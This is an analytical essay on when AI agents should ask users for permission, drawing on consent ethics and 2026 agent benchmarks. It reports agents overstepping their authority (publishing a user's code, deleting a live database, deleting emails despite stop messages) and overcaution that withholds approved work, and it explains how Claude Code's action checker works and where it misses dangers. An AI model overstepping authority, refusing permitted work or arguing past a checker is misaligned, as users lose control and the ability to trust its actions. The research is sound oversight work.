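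How people respond to cookie banners depends heavily on the banner's design. The European privacy group noyb (2024) describes a "consent banner fatigue" that makes people easier to pressure into agreeing every time. In an experiment by Nouwens and colleagues (2020), removing the option to refuse from a banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. France's data protection authority later fined Google and Facebook for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept, and Google added a "reject all" button in Europe.

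Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription might interact badly with another drug. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably right, because the software raised alerts that didn't matter for the patient. Some hospitals responded by ranking alerts by severity and letting only the more serious ones interrupt the doctor.

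In each of these cases, the designers changed when a question appeared, how it looked, or whether it appeared at all, rather than telling people to concentrate harder. The Chrome change succeeded, but it also shows that people can make the safer choice without understanding it. That may be good enough for a dangerous website, where nearly everyone wants the same thing, but it isn't enough for a decision that depends on what the user values.

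### Is a reflexive click consent?

Suppose an agent has asked nineteen small questions about the move, and the twentieth is "Confirm deposit settlement?" The user, who is on a call, taps "Confirm". In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, the tap satisfies the system's rules but is hardly an autonomous authorisation, because the user didn't understand what confirming would do.

It seems fair to treat a reflexive click as permission for the routine action the user expected, but not for a surprising one. Adults are free to agree without reading. Contract law generally holds people to terms they accepted unread, and patients may decline to hear about the risks of an operation. A user who thinks "these are always fine" has, in a way, decided to trust the agent, but only with the kind of action they expect. A user who has answered nineteen questions about vans and boxes isn't prepared for one about giving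 up money.

European data protection law treats unread requests similarly. Baker McKenzie's *EDPB publishes updated guidelines on consent under the GDPR*, a law firm's summary of official guidance, explains that a click may not count as valid consent if "click fatigue" has stopped people reading the question. These rules cover personal data, so they don't determine whether a tap authorises a deposit, but the summary says they make the organisation asking for consent responsible for finding a solution.

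There are good reasons to do the same for agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* argues that people can oversee an agent effectively only if they have the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. A user facing a stream of vague prompts can press "Deny" but often lacks the information to judge the request. The developer decides how many prompts appear and what they contain, and may have data showing that users approve nearly all of them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to constant approvals, an AI reviewer that users may have little or no control over.

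*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that whoever reviews an AI system's output shouldn't also benefit from its approval. This is impossible with a personal agent, because the user is both the reviewer and the person who wants the move finished. Every refusal delays the user's own plans. Attackers may also deliberately wear reviewers down until they approve something harmful, a risk anticipated in Google DeepMind work cited by the Singapore Consensus.

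The user is sometimes to blame for a careless approval. If the agent has asked only two questions all week, and in the second it plainly tells the user that the landlord will keep $180 for a carpet he had promised to replace, a user who accepts without reading bears most of the responsibility. If the same question was the twentieth prompt of the afternoon, more of the responsibility belongs to the developer. A log of the user pressing "Confirm" looks the same in both cases, so a court or a complaints team would also need to know what else the agent had asked that day.

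Approvals given by reflex can do further damage if the agent learns from them. Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the repetition may only reflect fatigue.

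## Do current agents notice the decisions that matter?

If users read only a few questions carefully, the agent has to choose the right ones to ask. In 2026, several research teams tested how well current models separate the decisions that matter from routine ones. In some tests, models made decisions that belonged to the user, and in others they held back work the user had clearly approved.

### Do models react to the right features?

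Pochampally built DelegationBench around 48 matched pairs of scenarios. The scenarios in each pair differ in only one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo the action, or whether other people will see it. In one pair, the agent is about to move a meeting to 3 p.m. The user either told it to do so or only asked it to review the calendar and report conflicts. A model that detects the difference should move the meeting less often when the user only asked for a report.

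Ten models judged each of the 156 scenarios five times. Researchers usually score a model by how often it agrees with human labels, such as those the three students gave these scenarios. To show how misleading such scores can be, Pochampally wrote a crude rule that searches the text for 15 phrases suggesting a missing fact and 14 words suggesting risk. The rule agreed with the students' majority on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. But its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19%), while the models' behaviour moved in the expected direction in 46% to 71%.

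Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so comparing its score with the models' scores isn't fair. But it shows that a program can score well by spotting alarming words. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students more often than any other model (73.4%), but raising the stakes didn't change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs that tested stakes.

The table shows how each change affected the share of trials in which a model chose to act. Each range covers the ten models.

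| Change to the scenario | Effect on how often models acted |
|---|---|
| The user didn't request the action | 78 to 100 points less often |
| Nobody can undo the action | 17 to 63 points less often |
| A mistake would cost more | 0 to 65 points less often |
| Other people will see the result | From 17 points less often to 2 points more often |

Models almost never took an action that the user hadn't requested. The students were less strict, and a majority of them still favoured acting in 8 of those 12 cases. Whether an action had an audience made hardly any difference to the models, although most people in the earlier experiment had wanted to preview an email to a professor.

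The figures for stakes and reversibility are shaky. In 13 of those 24 pairs, something else changed too, such as whether the task could succeed. When Pochampally left these pairs out, the effect of higher stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol shrank from 42 points to 12, while the effect on Claude Opus 4.8 grew to 100 points. The figures for each feature also come from only three types of situation.

The models under-escalated in 20% to 59% of the cases where most students would have stopped, and over-escalated in 19% to 29% of the cases where most would have acted. But the students agreed only moderately. The vote was two to one in 70 of the 149 scenarios that had a majority, and seven more scenarios had no majority. Each student matched the other two on 74% to 80% of scenarios, so the best model came close to the score a fourth student might have got.

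### Judging an action and carrying it out

The format of a test affects the answer. Pochampally put 48 scenarios to each model in five formats that were meant to be equivalent, including a menu of four options, the same menu in varying order, and an open question. The format changed how often Claude Opus 4.8 chose to act by at most 4.2 percentage points, but changed GPT-OSS-20B's choices by up to 52.5 points. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with chatbots, whose multiple-choice answers didn't match what they wrote when they could answer freely.

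Every model asked the user less often when it had to do the work itself than when it only judged a scenario. Pochampally based the sandbox tasks on the same 48 scenarios, and the model could always question the user. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but asked in only 4.2% of the tasks. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rate fell from 40.0% to 6.7%.

Some of this drop may have occurred because models choosing their own actions picked safer ones that needed no permission. But in most tasks, the models did roughly what they had been more hesitant about when judging. They used the tool from the original scenario in 60% to 84% of tasks, and two reviewers who checked a sample of those calls estimated that about 95% carried out the original action.

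Pochampally doesn't claim to know why. The two settings differed in several ways. A model doing the work saw no proposed action and had to compose its own, answered in a different format, and read nothing about permission. The last difference is a plausible cause, because asking a model whether it needs permission reminds it to consider permission, but nobody has isolated its effect yet. A user who types "sort out my house move" doesn't include that reminder, so tests that only ask for a model's opinion probably make agents look more careful than they are.

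Models did much better when someone had written down the rule. Pochampally gave three models written policies that settled whether to act or ask, and they chose correctly between 97.3% and 100% of the time. All six mistakes were unnecessary questions. The same models also decided correctly in all 17 situations adapted from a test of retail customer service. These cases were simple and partly artificial, but they suggest that current models can follow an instruction such as "ask before cancelling any contract". Models have more difficulty when the user hasn't given such an instruction and they have to work out for themselves that they should ask before cancelling.

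### How often do agents exceed their authority?

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* describes a larger test of behaviour, AuthorizationBench. Its 286 tasks cover areas such as travel, finance and office work, and are based on 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its user authorised. Each task has a hidden list of actions the user hasn't authorised. The software doesn't block those actions, but the agent can always finish the task without them. In one run, a user asked the agent to find out why some code wouldn't compile and to consult a forum. The agent found the right fix, but also published the user's sensitive code in a forum reply.

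Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step). The agent took an action on the list in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the combinations. Changing the harness alone could change the rate. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, exceeded its authority in 13.5% of runs in one harness and 18.9% in another.

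Agents that finished the task were about as likely to have taken an unauthorised action as agents that didn't finish. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.3 each finished about 95% of the tasks, and 19.1% of all finished runs included an unauthorised action. A user who checks only the results, such as whether the van is booked and the broadband has ended, would miss many of these actions.

Overall, agents overstepped at nearly the same rate with high reasoning effort (19.1%) as with low effort (19.3%). In 91 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the unauthorised action would directly damage someone's safety or privacy and in 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. If the agents had been weighing the consequences for the user, the difference should have been larger.

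In 87 other pairs, agents took unauthorised actions more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when outsiders planted malicious instructions (17.6%), which is a well-known danger. Ordinary pressures can come from a file in the user's workspace, a message from another person, or the way the user phrased the request.

The researchers overstate their result when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. They built the tasks from cases in which agents had already overstepped and added pressure to overstep to each one, so the tasks don't represent ordinary errands. On the other hand, they counted only the oversteps listed for each task, so they may have missed others.

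Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't ask. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, but this correlation doesn't show that asking prevented overstepping. Agents may ask more readily when a limit is easy to see, and in those tasks they might have respected it anyway. The simulated user also never grew tired of questions or approved something without thinking, as a real person might.

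Agents still took an unauthorised action in about one in seven of the runs where they asked a question, perhaps because they had asked about something else. How often they asked varied widely by model, from 8.3% of runs for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 45.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.

### What do users report?

Users' complaints also suggest that agents escalate too little. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent departing from what its user expected. In 276 of these, the agent had done something consequential or hard to reverse without asking, while in only 81 it had asked needlessly. Another 498 described an agent doing work outside the task.

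These counts don't measure how often either error happens, because nobody knows how many tasks the same users delegated without posting about them. People tend to post about experiences that annoyed or alarmed them, so they are more likely to report a deleted folder than an unnecessary question. They also can't report an action they never noticed. Most of the posts came from communities about coding or running models at home. The sorting model also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample.

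Mittal and colleagues found direct evidence that the Reddit posts are a poor guide to how often each kind of failure happens. They showed 73 experienced agent users short scenarios of five kinds of failure and asked whether anything similar had happened to them. The failures reported most on Reddit were not the ones that most participants had experienced, and the two rankings were essentially unrelated.

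The survey also asked how serious each of the 23 kinds of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Participants generally expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice. They rated under-escalation as both serious and hard to notice, and gave needless questions an average of only 1.9 out of 5 for seriousness. Under-escalation can be hard to notice because a bank statement sent without permission may leave no trace except a line in the "Sent" folder, whereas a needless question appears on the user's screen.

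Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, often by imagining it. Those who had experienced a failure rated it less serious and easier to notice than those who hadn't did. Experience may have reassured them. But people can report only the failures they noticed, so anyone who had missed a serious one would have said it had never happened to them.

Published incidents are biased in a similar way, since newspapers rarely cover an agent that asked an unnecessary question. They are more useful for showing what users could do once something had gone wrong. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found all 12 both where users took part in each step and where the agent worked mostly alone. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's live database although he had told it to change nothing, and he learned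 of the deletion only afterwards. Wang and colleagues argue that what a user can see, stop or undo depends on how much the agent does between check-ins as well as on the model.

### When agents hold back approved work

Other tests found the opposite error far more common. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) gave models 106 descriptions of an agent about to act at work, along with the available evidence, and asked whether the action should go ahead or wait for review. The correct answer was to go ahead in 56 cases and to wait in 50. Across 30 combinations of model and settings, the models wrongly held back approved work 28.1% of the time and wrongly allowed unsafe work 1.0% of the time.

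Serdar and Mertayak based many of the scenarios on public scandals, then wrote mirror versions in which the evidence had cleared the action. In one scenario, which resembles Australia's Robodebt scheme, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a method that a legal review has called unlawful. All 30 combinations correctly withheld the notices. In the mirror version, the agent is about to send one notice, and three separate checks have confirmed the debt and the legal basis for collecting it. Even so, 24 of the 30 combinations withheld the notice. Overall, the models were right in 98.5% of the original versions and 63.8% of the mirrors.

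The measured size of this problem depends on who decides the right answers. When Serdar and Mertayak replaced their own labels with the majority view of three outside raters, the rate of wrongly held work rose to 41.1%, but the gap between incidents and mirrors shrank from about 35 points to about 4. In one mirror, every combination held back a credit increase that had passed its fairness checks. Those may be 30 mistakes, or the scenario may have left out information a careful reviewer would want. The models also only read about the actions, under a prompt that told them to act as gatekeepers, and never used a tool.

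In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out four versions of each of 1,000 tasks. The versions used similar tools and steps but varied in whether the task looked risky and whether it was permitted. GPT-5.5 avoided 99.5% of the forbidden actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99.9% and 40.4%. At the other extreme, a version of Qwen3.8-27B without its usual safeguards completed 90.2% of the risky-looking permitted tasks but avoided only 66.4% of the forbidden actions.

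The table sets the four tests side by side, with the range across the models or combinations in each.

| Test | Task for the model | Went ahead wrongly | Held back wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pochampally | Judge everyday actions | 20–59% | 19–29% |
| *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* | Carry out everyday tasks under pressure | 11–27% | Not measured |
| Serdar and Mertayak | Judge workplace actions, many modelled on scandals | 0–6% | 11–80% |
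| Yang and colleagues | Carry out harmful tasks and harmless ones that look risky | 0–34% | 10–95% |

The last figure includes tasks that a model failed because it wasn't capable enough. That probably explains much of the 95%, which came from a very small model.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies tested different things. Yang and colleagues disguised harmful requests, many of them involving cybercrime, so their forbidden tasks mostly test whether an agent will refuse a user who wants something harmful. Developers have trained models to refuse such requests for years. In many of Serdar and Mertayak's unsafe cases, the danger was either well known or stated in the evidence. The agents in AuthorizationBench had legitimate requests from well-meaning users, and had to notice that their own way of carrying out a request went further than the user had allowed.

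If this reading is right, current models are fairly good at recognising harm and much worse at recognising whose decision it is. An agent handling a house move could then make both errors. It might refuse to send a bank statement that the user had told it to send, because the task resembles a data leak, and then accept the landlord's deduction, because a polite email doesn't look harmful. This explanation is an inference from comparing studies that used different models and labels, and none of them tested it.

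### Why do agents misjudge what matters?

In experiments, models have often taken risks that they could recognise when asked. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, collected 328 cases in which an agent had taken a risky step, and used each case for three tests. In the first, a model read a short summary of what the agent had done and answered whether it was risky. For example, the summary might describe an agent deleting files from a user's nearly full disk without checking whether they were important. In the second, the model judged the full record of the agent's actions. In the third, it took over just before the risky step and continued the task. Models recognised more than 98% of the risks in the summaries and 78.2% in the full records, but behaved safely in only 13.3% of cases when they continued the task themselves.

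The real gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Every summary and record described something risky, so a model that tended to answer "yes" would have scored well without understanding much. Tang and colleagues also chose cases where agents had already gone wrong, and counted only the top safety score as a pass. The models they tested dated from 2023 to early 2025.

Still, adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised GPT-4o's share of safe continuations from 9.1% to 53.6%, which suggests that it had relevant knowledge but wasn't applying it. The newer models Pochampally tested showed a similar drop from judging to acting. Tang and colleagues suggest that this may happen because developers do most safety training in conversations rather than in tasks with tools.

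An agent can also lose an instruction that it was following. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting emails without asking. It ignored several messages telling it to stop, and she had to run to the computer to shut it down.

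Yue's explanation is that her real inbox was too large for the agent's context, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. When a conversation exceeds that limit, the software may summarize the earlier parts, a step called compaction. Here the summary apparently left out her instruction to wait, so the agent still had its task and access to the inbox but not the limit on its authority.

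This explanation is plausible but unproven. It comes from Yue, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) presents it only as her account. It also doesn't account for her messages telling the agent to stop, which she sent later. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, and might have missed one. Even so, the case shows why a successful trial on a small job is weak evidence about a large one. A user who writes "don't agree anything with the landlord until I've seen it" on the first day of a move can't assume that the agent still has that instruction after reading 300 emails.

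Sometimes a decision's importance isn't visible from the decision alone. The landlord's request for $180 looks routine unless the agent connects it with last spring's email about a free carpet. Whether a user would mind paying depends on the user's values, and even doctors often misread their patients' values. It would be surprising if agents did well at this, but the four tests provide little evidence either way because they mostly measure whether an agent had permission. Pochampally's pairs on stakes come closest to testing whether a model notices what matters, but their scenarios spelled out the stakes in a few sentences.

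Many people suspect that training teaches agents to keep going when they should ask. If developers reward a model for finishing tasks, a run that ends with a good question may get no more reward than one that fails. Serdar and Mertayak point out that many tests have the same flaw. They score only completion, so an agent gets no credit for waiting, and one that properly declines to act scores the same as one that crashes. Sturgeon and colleagues suspect a related tension in chatbots between training them to follow instructions and having them leave important choices to people.

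None of these studies compared models trained with and without such a reward, so this cause remains a conjecture. The indirect evidence is mixed. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in two harnesses. In OpenClaw, whose instructions push the model to keep using its tools until the task is complete, it finished 36.6% of the permitted tasks that looked risky, compared with 28.1% in Codex. This shows that pressure to finish can make an agent bolder, but the pressure came from the harness rather than training, and the agent took almost no additional forbidden actions. In AuthorizationBench, the combinations that finished more tasks didn't overstep more often, as we would expect them to if the conjecture were right.

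Training rewards can change how models ask questions. Serdar and Mertayak cite HiL-Bench, a test in which agents lack facts they need. Its developers rewarded a model during training for well-chosen questions, and the model became better at seeking help and completed more tasks. But those questions were about missing information, such as which Sarah should get a bonus, and learning to ask them doesn't necessarily teach a model to ask for permission to pay it.

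## How can an agent ask less often and still ask about what matters?

An agent arranging a house move gets closer to finishing each time it decides not to ask a question. Anthropic's engineers call an agent "overeager" when it understands what its user wants and tries to help, but takes a step the user wouldn't have approved. In one case from the company's log, a user of a shared computer cluster said "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been a colleague's.

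Dr Spence and Dr McLellan had a similar conflict, since each favoured one course of treatment and also decided which risks to tell the patient about. The professional standard protected this arrangement because it let doctors, who wanted to proceed, decide as a profession what they had to tell patients. An agent that judges alone whether to ask before its next step is in much the same position, so it shouldn't be the only judge.

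### Who should judge what matters?

Developers can let the agent decide when to ask, write a fixed list of actions it must always ask about, or add a checker (a separate automated system that reviews proposed actions before they run).

| Judge | Main advantage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Has read everything relevant to the job | Treats a step as permitted because it helps to finish the task |
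| A fixed list | Is predictable, and the agent can't argue with it | Stops harmless actions that match an entry and misses harmful ones that nobody listed |
| A separate checker | Can weigh the circumstances without having to finish the task | Recognises a danger but misjudges what the user has agreed to |

The agent may be the only one of the three to have read both the landlord's proposal and last spring's email about the carpet, so developers should leave it some of the judgement. A sensible division lets the agent add questions but never drop one that the list or the checker requires.

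The simplest entry on a fixed list is a spending limit. With a limit of $100, the agent asks before making an expensive booking, however confident it is. But it also asks before paying the first month's rent, which the user has already agreed to pay, and it doesn't ask before sending the bank statement, because sending it costs nothing.

A list can refer to effects instead of prices. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it produces legal effects concerning them or "similarly significantly affects" them, with exceptions such as decisions necessary for a contract with the person. The article is mainly about organisations that make decisions about people, such as a bank refusing a loan, whereas an agent makes decisions on its user's behalf. But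 an agent that used the same criterion would ask about the deposit settlement at any price, and perhaps about the bank statement too.

Read literally, "legal effects" would also cover every small purchase, such as a roll of packing tape. A list with such an entry also can't be applied without someone judging which effects are significant enough to meet the other half of the test.

The European Commission proposed restructuring Article 22 in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. A draft compromise between member states in the Council appears to have removed that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* lists the article as still in force in the EU, while the UK has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D in its own version of the law.

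Fixed lists work best for instructions that must never fail, and current models follow explicit rules well. A user can tell Claude Code in conversation not to do something, but Anthropic's documentation warns that the instruction may disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. Summer Yue explained the loss of her emails this way. For a hard guarantee, the documentation recommends a fixed rule that blocks the action. But no list covers everything. The engineers who built Claude Code's auto mode admit that their list of dangerously broad permissions will inevitably be incomplete.

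### How Claude Code's checker works

Auto mode combines a fixed list with a checker. According to Anthropic's documentation, an action goes through these steps until one of them settles it:

1. The software applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a question.
2. It lets through actions that only read information and edits inside the project folder, with a few exceptions.
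3. It sends nearly everything else to the checker, a second AI model that allows or blocks the action.
4. If the checker blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to continue.

When an action is blocked, the agent may therefore find another route or decide to ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Users can also open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so the user gets fewer requests for information as well as for permission.

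The checker's quick first pass outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reasons about whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions. The first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of them, and the two passes together wrongly blocked only 0.4%. But adding the second pass also raised the share of dangerous actions that the checker missed, from 6.6% to 17% (about nine actions) on a set of 52 real overeager actions.

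In most of the misses the engineers examined, the checker had identified the danger but mistakenly treated an earlier remark as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's shared history. The engineers tried to correct this by rewriting the checker's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

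The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or what the agent found in files and on web pages. The engineers left out the explanations because an agent could argue persuasively but wrongly, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the step earlier. They left out the files and web pages because these may contain hostile instructions. When they put both back, the checker did worse at catching overeager actions.

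This design makes the checker harder to fool, but the checker can't account for a fact that only the agent has read. In the stained carpet case, it would compare the $180 deduction the agent was about to accept with the user's $200 limit. It would have no reason to object, because it wouldn't have access to the landlord's promise to replace the carpet anyway. Such a checker is much better suited to judging whether the agent has authority to act than whether a fact is material.

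Anthropic's evidence from real use comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The accounts involved had agreed to let the company analyse their data. Anthropic had a model grade each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of sessions with manual approval. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

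Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often ordinary sessions go wrong. The comparison could also mislead if the safety systems flagged the two kinds of session at different rates. Suppose six in every thousand sessions were harmful under each method, and the systems flagged all six. If they also flagged 94 harmless sessions under manual approval and 244 under auto mode, the shares would be 6% and 2.4%, even though the two methods were equally safe. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates that would rule this out. Users with riskier work may also have preferred to approve actions themselves. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally.

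### Giving permission in advance

Better judges can cut the number of needless questions, but a user may also want to settle a whole class of decisions once. Biobanks, which store tissue samples and health data for research, have a similar problem because they need consent for studies that nobody has designed yet. They have considered several kinds of consent:

- **Specific consent:** the donor agrees to each study separately. A user would approve each booking.
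- **Broad consent:** the donor agrees once to certain kinds of research. A user might allow ordinary moving expenses up to $600.
- **Blanket consent:** the donor agrees once to all future research. A user would tell the agent to do whatever it thinks best.
- **Dynamic consent:** the donor follows the biobank's work on a digital platform and can change or withdraw consent at any time. A user would have a settings page and a record of what the agent had done.

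*Context-Relative Norms Determine the Appropriate Type of Consent in Clinical Biobanks* explains that broad consent differs from blanket consent because ethics committees check that later studies stay within the biobank's scope. By analogy, a standing permission is closer to broad consent than to blanket consent only if a checker reviews how the agent uses it.

*Dynamic consent* (2024) reports that critics of broad consent argue it isn't informed enough or gives donors too little control. The philosopher Neil Manson answers in *The biobank consent debate* (2019) that people can be well informed about kinds of research without knowing each study. That seems right for a house move too, since a user can understand what "ordinary moving expenses" means without seeing every receipt.

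Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed meta-consent, which lets people choose how they will be asked for consent. In *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data* (2017), they invited 1,000 Danish adults to try a smartphone app, and 221 completed it. For each type of data and research, users chose whether researchers should ask every time, ask rarely (broad consent), use the data without asking (blanket consent), or never use it. The app also estimated how many future requests these choices would bring. Half the users finished within about four and a half minutes.

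Preferences depended heavily on who would use the data. For public research, 45.2% gave blanket consent and 29.9% wanted to be asked every time. For commercial research, the figures were only 15.4% and 62.0%. Almost nobody refused. People who agreed to take part may care more about such choices than those who declined, and because the app collected only anonymous data, their answers didn't affect how anyone's real records were used. Still, no single setting would have suited most of these people for every kind of research. Similarly, an agent's users may want to be asked about every document it shares but few of its bookings. Like the app, an agent could also estimate how often it would ask, telling its user, for example, "With these settings, I would have asked you eleven questions last month."

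Manson objects that biobanks have no duty to offer meta-consent. If you ask to borrow a camera for a long trip and explain that you'll be out of reach, you don't wrong its owner, who can say no. Likewise, a biobank may propose one set of terms and recruit other people if somebody declines. Tracking everyone's choices would also cost money that could go to research. Ploug and Holm reply in *The biobank consent debate: why 'meta-consent' is still the solution!* that this account of the costs is incomplete.

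Manson's objection is weaker for agents. A biobank has to balance a donor's wishes against the public's interest in research, while an agent is supposed to work for its user. Software can also easily store each person's preferences. But people still have to set those preferences, and long questionnaires put them off (Freiberger, 2026). *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, the paper that makes this point, proposes an agent that answers websites' privacy requests, starting from a short self-assessment of how much the user knows and cares about privacy. The agent would handle routine requests, escalate unclear or risky ones, and let the user review its reasons and override it. Nobody has tested the proposal on users yet.

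### When does a standing permission run out?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001) that people consent to an action only under some description of it. Their consent doesn't automatically cover the action's consequences or its more specific features, even if these follow from what they agreed to. A patient may agree to a genetic test without agreeing to receive bad news, if nobody explained what a positive result would mean. On this view, a user who allowed the agent to "cancel the old utilities" hasn't thereby agreed to pay a $200 exit fee.

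If applied strictly, this would make standing permissions useless, because every action has features the user never considered, such as the colour of the van. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, accept that consent can never be fully specific, and argue that more specific consent isn't always ethically better. Materiality is a reasonable limit. A standing permission stops applying when an action differs from the user's description in a way that could change what the user would choose. "Pay the removal firm up to $600" covers a van of any colour, but not a $550 payment to a firm that has lost its insurance.

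Auto mode already interprets permission narrowly. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who wants to clear a blocked action must name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. The approval covers only that action unless the user makes it a standing permission. This will sometimes annoy people who thought their meaning was obvious, but the strictness is understandable because the checker's most common serious mistake was inferring too much from an earlier remark.

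Permissions can also become outdated. *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study* quotes research suggesting that donors' initial preferences don't reliably predict their opinions years later. A standing permission should therefore have an end date as well as a scope, and it can also have conditions. In Manson's camera example, the owner may lend the camera for a fixed period and insist on a call before anyone uses it in the rain. A user could similarly write, "Until the 20th, pay ordinary moving costs up to $600 in total, but ask me before paying a deposit that we can't get back."

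### Plans and grouped questions

An agent can also ask the user to approve a whole plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can research a task but normally can't edit the project until the user approves its plan. The user can edit the plan, send it back, or approve it and then either let auto mode supervise the work or review each edit. Users reject plans far more often than individual commands, which suggests they may find plans easier to judge.

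An approved plan lets the agent take the steps it describes without asking again, so it should also state when the agent will return to the user. A plan for the house move could propose a van on the 16th for up to $600 and broadband changes from the same date. It could also say that the agent will collect evidence about the deposit but agree nothing with the landlord, and that it will ask again if any fee exceeds $50. The user can then make most of the week's decisions at once, without approving fees that the agent hasn't found yet.

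An agent can often hold questions that come up later and ask them together. Suppose each interruption takes four minutes of a user's concentration and each question takes another minute to answer. Asking eight questions in one message would then take 12 minutes of the user's time, compared with 40 if the agent asked them separately. Grouping also helps when the answers depend on each other, as with the dates for the van, the broadband and the cleaner.

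The agent shouldn't hold back a question if waiting would lose the last available van. A grouped message should start with the decision that matters most and let the user answer each question separately. If one button approved everything, a user could give up part of the deposit while agreeing to buy boxes.

### Undo periods and reports after the fact

For smaller decisions, the agent can act first and then report what it did, if the user can still reverse the result. Suppose the agent is 97% sure about the movers' slot and a wrong choice would cost $10. Acting silently costs 30 cents on average, while asking costs a dollar. If reading a one-line report takes five cents' worth of the user's attention and lets them fix four out of five mistakes for free, the average cost falls to 11 cents.

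With the broadband, where an unwanted cancellation would cost $400, the same report would leave an average cost of $2.45. A careful answer to a question costs only $1, so the agent should still ask. An undo period is also worth little if it ends before the user looks. A user who reads messages every evening will catch almost no mistakes during a two-hour period that starts at noon.

An agent can offer a similar choice before it acts, by announcing that it will send an email at six o'clock unless the user objects. This is reasonable if the user has already authorised the email. The announcement can't replace authorisation, because silence is poor evidence of consent. O'Neill notes that people who don't object may have failed to notice or understand what was happening. The agent therefore needs an actual answer from the user about the landlord's deduction, however long it waits.

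Programmers already rely heavily on review after the fact. In one of Claude Code's modes, the agent edits files freely and the user reviews the changes afterwards, which is practical because programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files. An agent handling a house move can't take back a bank statement it has emailed. Its evening report should start with whatever the user can still change and give the deadline for each change.

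### What a good question contains

When an agent does have to ask, its question must describe the action well enough for the answer to count as permission. Manson and O'Neill explain that anyone who asks for explicit consent must state the nature, purpose, effects and risks of what they propose. *Montgomery* adds reasonable alternatives to this list. Freiberger would have an agent explain what it is uncertain about and why this matters to the user. The user also needs to know the deadline and what will happen if they don't reply.

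For the broadband contract, the agent could write:

> Your broadband contract at the old flat runs until 30 April. Ending it on the 16th would cost $200. Moving it to the new flat would cost $40, and you'd keep paying $35 a month. I suggest moving it, unless the new flat already has a connection. I don't know whether anyone at the old flat will still need it. Should I move it, cancel it or leave it alone? The provider needs to know by Thursday for a change on the 16th. If I don't hear from you by then, I'll leave it alone and the monthly payments will continue.

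This takes longer to read than "Confirm broadband cancellation?", but it asks about a choice the user can recognise, and every answer is equally easy to give. If the user doesn't reply, the agent does nothing, which costs $35 a month but leaves every option open. The agent should leave out anything the user has already settled, such as the sentence about other people in the old flat if the user has said it will be empty.

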